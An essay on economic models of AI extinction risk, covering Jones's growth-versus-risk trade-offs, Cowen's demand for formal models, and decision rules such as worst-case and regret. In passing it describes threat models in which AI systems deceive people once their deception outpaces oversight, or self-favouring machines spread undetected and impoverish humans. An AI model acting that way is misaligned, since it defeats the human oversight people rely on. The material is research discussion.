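Narayanan and Kapoor say that governments owe people an explanation especially when a policy is costly, so the burden of proof applies to spending as well. At the figure Gilson uses, 8% of GDP is about $2.5 trillion a year. To raise that much in taxes, a government would need a better justification than an average over ranges that Jones chose by judgment.

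## The case for modeling and the alternatives to it

Defenders of formal models can agree that an average over guessed ranges doesn't justify a tax of $2.5 trillion a year. They value models mainly because an economist who builds one has to write down every assumption. Other people can then check whether the conclusion follows and see which inputs are worth arguing about.

Lashkari disputes most of the assumptions in Jones's paper on safety spending, but he praises Jones for making them simple and transparent. He begins and ends his slides with a plea not to abandon important problems for lack of data. In the lecture published by the Australian Treasury, Andrew Leigh concedes that expected values are hard to use when nobody can specify the probabilities. He still thinks giving up cost-benefit analysis would mean losing "a disciplined way to reckon with the scale of the loss".

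Leigh gives an example of this discipline. Economists often discount the future at 3–5% a year. Applied to human lives, a 5% rate implies that Christopher Columbus's life counts for more than the lives of all eight billion people alive today, because 5% compounded over 500 years is a factor of about 39 billion. Few people would accept that, but someone who thought 5% was reasonable might never have noticed the implication without doing the calculation.

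### What Jones learned from his model

Jones's finding about unlimited wealth is a good test of this defense. The table extends his richer model to other growth rates. For each rate, it shows the highest one-time extinction risk worth taking to get that growth instead of the ordinary 2%.

| Curvature γ | AI brings 5% growth | 10% growth | 20% growth | Unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
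| 1 (log utility) | 18% | 36% | 56% | 100% |
| 2 | 3.2% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 1.9% | 2.2% | 2.6% |

Under log utility, it matters a great deal how fast AI makes the economy grow. At γ = 2, people who disagree about whether AI will bring 10% growth or infinite wealth are arguing over about two percentage points of acceptable risk. Jones told SIEPR that growth of 10% would be "just as good as a singularity". For unlimited consumption, Jones derives the formula

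break-even risk = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

where v is the value of a year of life in years of consumption, g₀ is growth without AI and r is the effective discount rate. With γ at 2, v at 6 and both rates at 2%, this is 1/7 × 1/2, or 7.1%. If a year of life were worth 12 years of consumption, the risk worth taking would be 3.8%.

The formula also shows that the value of infinite wealth depends on how far well-being can still rise before it reaches its ceiling. At γ = 1.01 the ceiling is 106 instead of 7, and Jones's planner would accept a 93% risk of extinction to reach it. The usual summary of the result, that infinite wealth is worth little once well-being has a ceiling, doesn't hold in this case.

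Jones was surprised by some of his own results, including how much the acceptable risk rises if AI also halves mortality. A surprising result can mean either that the modeler has learned something or that an assumption is wrong, and the modeler needs some way to tell which. Under log utility, unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones found this unappealing and focused on higher values of γ. When the spending model produced a budget he called "stunning", he took it as evidence that society spends too little. Both responses may be right, but nothing in the two models explains why he treated the results differently.

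### Cowen's challenge

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, has made the best-known demand for models of AI risk. His April 2023 blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, was a response to Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks had argued that evolution would favor AI systems over people, and put the chance of doom above 80%. Cowen asked why Hendrycks hadn't built a model, as evolutionary biologists and economists routinely do.

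Cowen suggested two assumptions for a formal model of AI risk. The first is that AIs will at first evolve to please people, because people will copy and recommend the ones that please them. The second is that people can offer AIs contracts that reward good work, as employers do with staff. If the AIs don't mind risk, he wrote, such contracts might work perfectly.

In May, Cowen repeated the challenge on the podcast EconTalk. In the passage quoted in *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, he says that anyone worried about Covid or climate change can look at models and see them tested against data, but that after 20 years of discussion about AI and extinction, "there isn't a single model done". A description of the episode in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) adds a political reason for the demand: he thinks people worried about AI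 are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over an uncertain danger.

In one reply's thought experiment, someone ten million years ago tries to model the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees would pose to the descendants of ground sloths. The animals lived on different continents, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. There was no trend to extrapolate, so the modeler would have had to speculate about apes inventing weapons. This is a good argument that a danger can be real before anyone can model it usefully, but it doesn't help distinguish real dangers from imaginary ones, which are just as hard to model.

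Another participant took up the challenge and offered $300 for a model of how AI might improve itself. Players of a factory-building computer game can use mines to make more mines until they cover every ore deposit. A compiler, which turns code into a form computers can run, can also improve its own code, but the gains soon run out. Both fit the phrase "recursive self-improvement", but their gains change differently from one round to the next. A system that gets 10% better every round is over 100 times better after 50 rounds, but if the gain starts at 10% and halves each round, the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. As a sanity check, the participant proposed that the model shouldn't imply that AI would already have destroyed humanity in 1982.

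A third participant built a simple simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with people's wishes, then rapidly less aligned once their skill at deception exceeds people's ability to oversee them. The participant reported that Cowen agreed it was "cool, but not actual evidence".

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, the economists Ely and Szentes (2024) model competing firms that use AI to produce both goods and more AI. Some machines promote their own kind at the expense of useful output. If firms can't see perfectly what their machines are doing, such machines upset every efficient arrangement, and the only stable outcome reduces human consumption to catastrophic levels. When a draft appeared in October 2023, Cowen welcomed it in a post with the same title (2023), writing that "we finally have a model of some of these claims".

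He then listed assumptions he would change. Rising costs might stop the selfish machines from multiplying, the machines might displace other machines instead of people, and firms might offer them contracts rather than only destroying the ones they catch. This is how modeling is supposed to help. Cowen and the people he was challenging had been arguing about whether to be afraid, and they could now argue about costs and contracts.

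Economists can also use the argument about contracts to decide what to look for next. The usual way to get perfect work from an agent that doesn't mind risk is to make it bear the full loss from failure, and no contract can do that if failure kills everyone. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?*, a research guide for economists, mentions a related problem with a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll. He showed that simple contracts, which pay the agent a fixed share of the output, are best when an employer doesn't know everything the agent could do. His proof assumes that no action can severely harm the employer, and the guide notes that this assumption fails for AI agents.

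Cowen's demand is reasonable as a request to see people's assumptions, but it is a weaker reason for calm. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the writer Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of arguing in an earlier post that because we are completely uncertain about AI, things will be fine. The lack of a model for disaster would be reassuring only if someone had a good model of safety, and before October 2023 Cowen had offered only two assumptions that might go into one.

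The cost-benefit models don't meet his challenge either, because they take the probability of extinction as an input. A government would need both Ely and Szentes's explanation of how a disaster could come about and Jones's analysis of what to do if one is possible.

### What an unrealistic model can teach

Real firms don't work like the ones Ely and Szentes model, and no planner chooses for humanity. Philosophers and economists have long asked how anyone can learn from such unrealistic models. In 1978 the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Hal Varian compared many of them to caricatures, which distort reality on purpose to bring out one feature. On their account, an economist can trust a conclusion more if it still holds when the model distorts reality in a different way.

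Jones's finding passes one test of this kind. In one of their scenarios, Growiec and Prettner let the annual risk of extinction rise with consumption up to a limit, instead of treating extinction as a one-time risk. For γ above 1, their planner tolerates very little risk however fast AI makes the economy grow. For γ of 1 or less, the planner tolerates much more, and the amount depends on growth. But they changed only how the danger arises and kept the same type of formula for well-being. Because the result comes from that formula, their agreement is weaker support for Jones's finding than it appears.

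Dani Rodrik, a Harvard economist, suggests looking for a model's critical assumptions, those that would change the conclusion if made more realistic. A model can be wrong about everything else and still be useful. In Jones's simple model, population size isn't critical because it cancels out, but it becomes critical if AI changes it. In *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x-risk vs growth*, an online discussion, a commenter asks whether digital people who can copy themselves would count. The ceiling limits each person's well-being but not the total. If AI made it possible for ten times as many people to exist, all with unlimited consumption, total well-being in the running example would rise from 6 to 70, and a planner who counts them all would accept a 91% risk. If those people would eventually exist without AI, extinction would also prevent them from existing, and the planner would be far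 more cautious.

The economist Robert Sugden thinks of models as credible imaginary worlds. One of his examples is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households that only mildly prefer neighbors like themselves end up in sharply divided neighborhoods. Readers apply the model to real cities because they recognize the households and can see how the process would work. The less a model resembles anything familiar, the less it supports conclusions about the real world. Jones's planner is recognizable when the choice is between a pay rise and a slightly more dangerous job. The planner is less recognizable when the choice involves becoming 55 times richer and risking everyone's life at once, because hardly anyone has experience of either.

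Deciding how far to trust a model's results in the real world requires human judgment, because no calculation inside the model can settle the question. Erica Thompson, whose book *Escape from Model Land* critiques mathematical modeling, discusses this role for judgment in *On the abuse (and proper use) of climate models*, an interview with Roberts.

### Whether words would have done as well

Some readers of Jones's paper thought the equations added nothing. One commenter in the online discussion wrote that the paper would persuade nobody and that its point could be made "just as well in words", since so many of the numbers are unknown or matters of opinion.

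People had reached similar conclusions without equations. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in exchange for answers to humanity's greatest questions. Jones's comparable figure, for 10% growth at γ = 3, is 1.9%. The benefits are different, so the match is partly luck, but introspection was clearly enough to make Aaronson cautious.

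Introspection helps less when the question changes. If AI also halves mortality, Jones's 1.9% becomes 26.5%, and few people could have guessed the size of that jump. Verbal summaries also go wrong. According to one in the same discussion, someone whose well-being has a ceiling won't give up much to "achieve or avoid" enormously good or terrible futures. That is right about good futures. But if terrible futures include extinction, Jones found the opposite, since the planners close to their ceiling are the ones who refuse to gamble.

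Some formulas only restate a verbal argument. To explain why societies neglect extinction risk, for example, Leigh writes an inequality in which the marginal social benefit of prevention exceeds the marginal private benefit, but he calculates nothing from it.

There is little evidence that the models have changed anyone's mind about AI. Jones was surprised by his results, and Cowen first responded to the model he had asked for by suggesting different assumptions. But informal argument did no better at changing minds in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Models have had a clearer effect on other modelers. For example, harsimony could replace Jones's treatment of population growth because Jones had written it down, and several economists have since added the option to wait.

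The charge that economists favor what they can write as an equation has better support. The research guide says that because economists like to study trade-offs, work on extreme outcomes such as existential catastrophe may be difficult to publish. In an online comment, Growiec says that reviewers hate unfamiliar set-ups, while small changes to established models get into journals much more easily. If both are right, economics journals will publish more models in which AI is a tempting gamble with a sensible answer than models in which people lose control of the economy. Ely and Szentes show that economists can write the second kind, so the bias comes more from what journals accept than from what mathematics can express.

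### Rules that avoid a single probability

Critics who reject cost-benefit models still need some way to choose. The next table applies five decision rules to the running example, in which holding back is worth 6 and successful AI is worth 7. The planner knows that the extinction risk is either zero or the higher figure at the top of the column, and must choose before finding out which.

| Rule | 0% or 10% | 0% or 20% | 0% or 40% |
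|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility, if both are equally likely | go ahead | go ahead | hold back |
| Forbid any chance of extinction | hold back | hold back | hold back |
| Best worst case | go ahead | hold back | hold back |
| Smallest possible regret | go ahead | go ahead | hold back |
| Choose only what is better in both cases | go ahead | no answer | no answer |

**Precaution.** A ban on any action that might cause extinction needs no probabilities, but it treats a one-in-a-billion chance the same as a 40% chance. It also fails when every option carries some chance of extinction. If AI would prevent a pandemic that might otherwise kill everyone, the rule forbids both building the AI and holding back. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle. The version that governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration avoids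 the problem by calling for "cost-effective measures", which brings back the weighing of costs.

The worst-case rule in the third row, which Lashkari suggested, gives an answer even when both options are dangerous, but the answer depends on which dangers the planner considers. If the AI carries a risk of up to 20%, the planner rejects it. But if holding back could mean a 10% chance of extinction by pandemic, the worst case for holding back is 5.4, below the AI's 5.6, so the planner builds the AI.

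The philosopher Stephen Gardiner would use a worst-case rule only when people lack reliable probabilities, face an outcome they can't accept, and care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees. Whether the last condition holds depends on the ceiling on utility that Jones discusses. The rule applies at γ = 2, where holding back secures 6 of a possible 7 points of utility, but not under log utility, where the possible gains have no limit. A planner can therefore decide whether to hold back without knowing the probability of extinction, but must still judge how much wealth is worth.

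Leigh draws a milder lesson from uncertainty. He would give prevention more weight when the probabilities are unknown, because nobody can learn from an extinction and try again. He doesn't say how much more weight, which a finance minister would need to know.

In scenario planning, planners can describe several futures in detail and ask how each policy would fare in them, instead of estimating one risk. The oil company Shell made the method famous in the 1970s. It suits AI in some ways, because a scenario can include lost freedom or broken institutions without anyone having to score them. Planners often use it to prepare for surprises and spot early warning signs, which they can do without choosing between the futures.

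When they do have to choose, they need a further rule, and a common one is to minimize the greatest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what people get and what they could have had. With a risk of 0% or 20%, a planner who goes ahead might regret it by 0.4 points, and one who holds back might regret it by a full point, so the rule favors going ahead. In the table, this rule always gives the same answer as the first row, because with two options and two scenarios, minimizing the greatest regret amounts to giving each scenario a probability of one half. The planner never states that probability. Replacing the 20% scenario with a 40% one reverses the decision, even if nobody has said how likely either is.

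**Resilience.** Narayanan and Kapoor favor the rule in the last row. *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced a research organization to study it. They call advanced AI transformative, but expect the pace of human and organizational change to limit its effects more than the pace of technical progress does. They favor "a broad portfolio of defenses" in which making AI systems safe is one part and resilience, now the most neglected part, becomes central.

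The last row of the table has no answer in two of the three columns because there are only two options to choose from. Advocates of resilience look for a third, such as protecting hospitals and power grids against cyberattacks. If that prevents enough ordinary damage to pay for itself, a government can go ahead without taking a view on the risk of extinction.

Beyond the easy cases, policymakers still have to weigh costs against benefits. Suppose a program permanently costs 1% of consumption and prevents ordinary damage worth 0.4%. A lower risk of catastrophe has to justify the remaining 0.6%. In the running example, that is worth paying if the program lowers the once-for-all extinction risk by at least 0.1 percentage points. Deciding whether it does requires the kind of judgment that Narayanan and Kapoor wanted to keep out of policy, but refusing to count any such benefit would be the same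 as setting it to zero. Calling resilience the most neglected defense also implies that more money would achieve more there than elsewhere, which is a comparison of costs and benefits even without numbers.

Resilience also works best against disasters that leave survivors. It could still prevent extinction by stopping a smaller crisis from growing, and there would be more time to do so if Kapoor and colleagues are right that society changes slowly. A modeler could represent their view with slower growth and a lower risk. At γ = 2, assuming growth of 5% instead of 10% reduces the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 3.2%, so the estimated risk would also have to fall by about a third for the model's advice to stay the same.

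### How to report a model

People who disagree about these rules could still agree on how economists should present their results. The research guide tells economists that their first virtue should be humility, since economic forecasts have a mixed record. In practice, that could mean a few habits:

- Label each input as measured, inferred from behavior or invented. Jones did this for his two annual risks, and the guesses about how well safety spending works need an equally plain label.
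- Give the range of results whenever a value judgment drives them, and put the share of cases that recommend nothing next to any average.
- Name the assumption that would reverse the advice if it changed. In the spending paper, this includes whether the cost of every year counts.
- State who is supposed to act on the result, and whether they could wait or choose a safer kind of AI instead.
- Show the answer under at least one other decision rule, such as the best worst case.
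- Publish the code, so that other people can find errors and try their own numbers.

A summary of this kind for Jones's 2023 paper might read: "If AI raised growth to 10% and nobody could wait or make it safer, a planner would accept a one-time extinction risk of between 1.9% and 36%, depending mostly on how much extra wealth improves the lives of people who are already rich. The actual risk is unknown." A journalist could print that in full. It keeps Jones's main finding without giving a government a number it could use to avoid responsibility for its decision.
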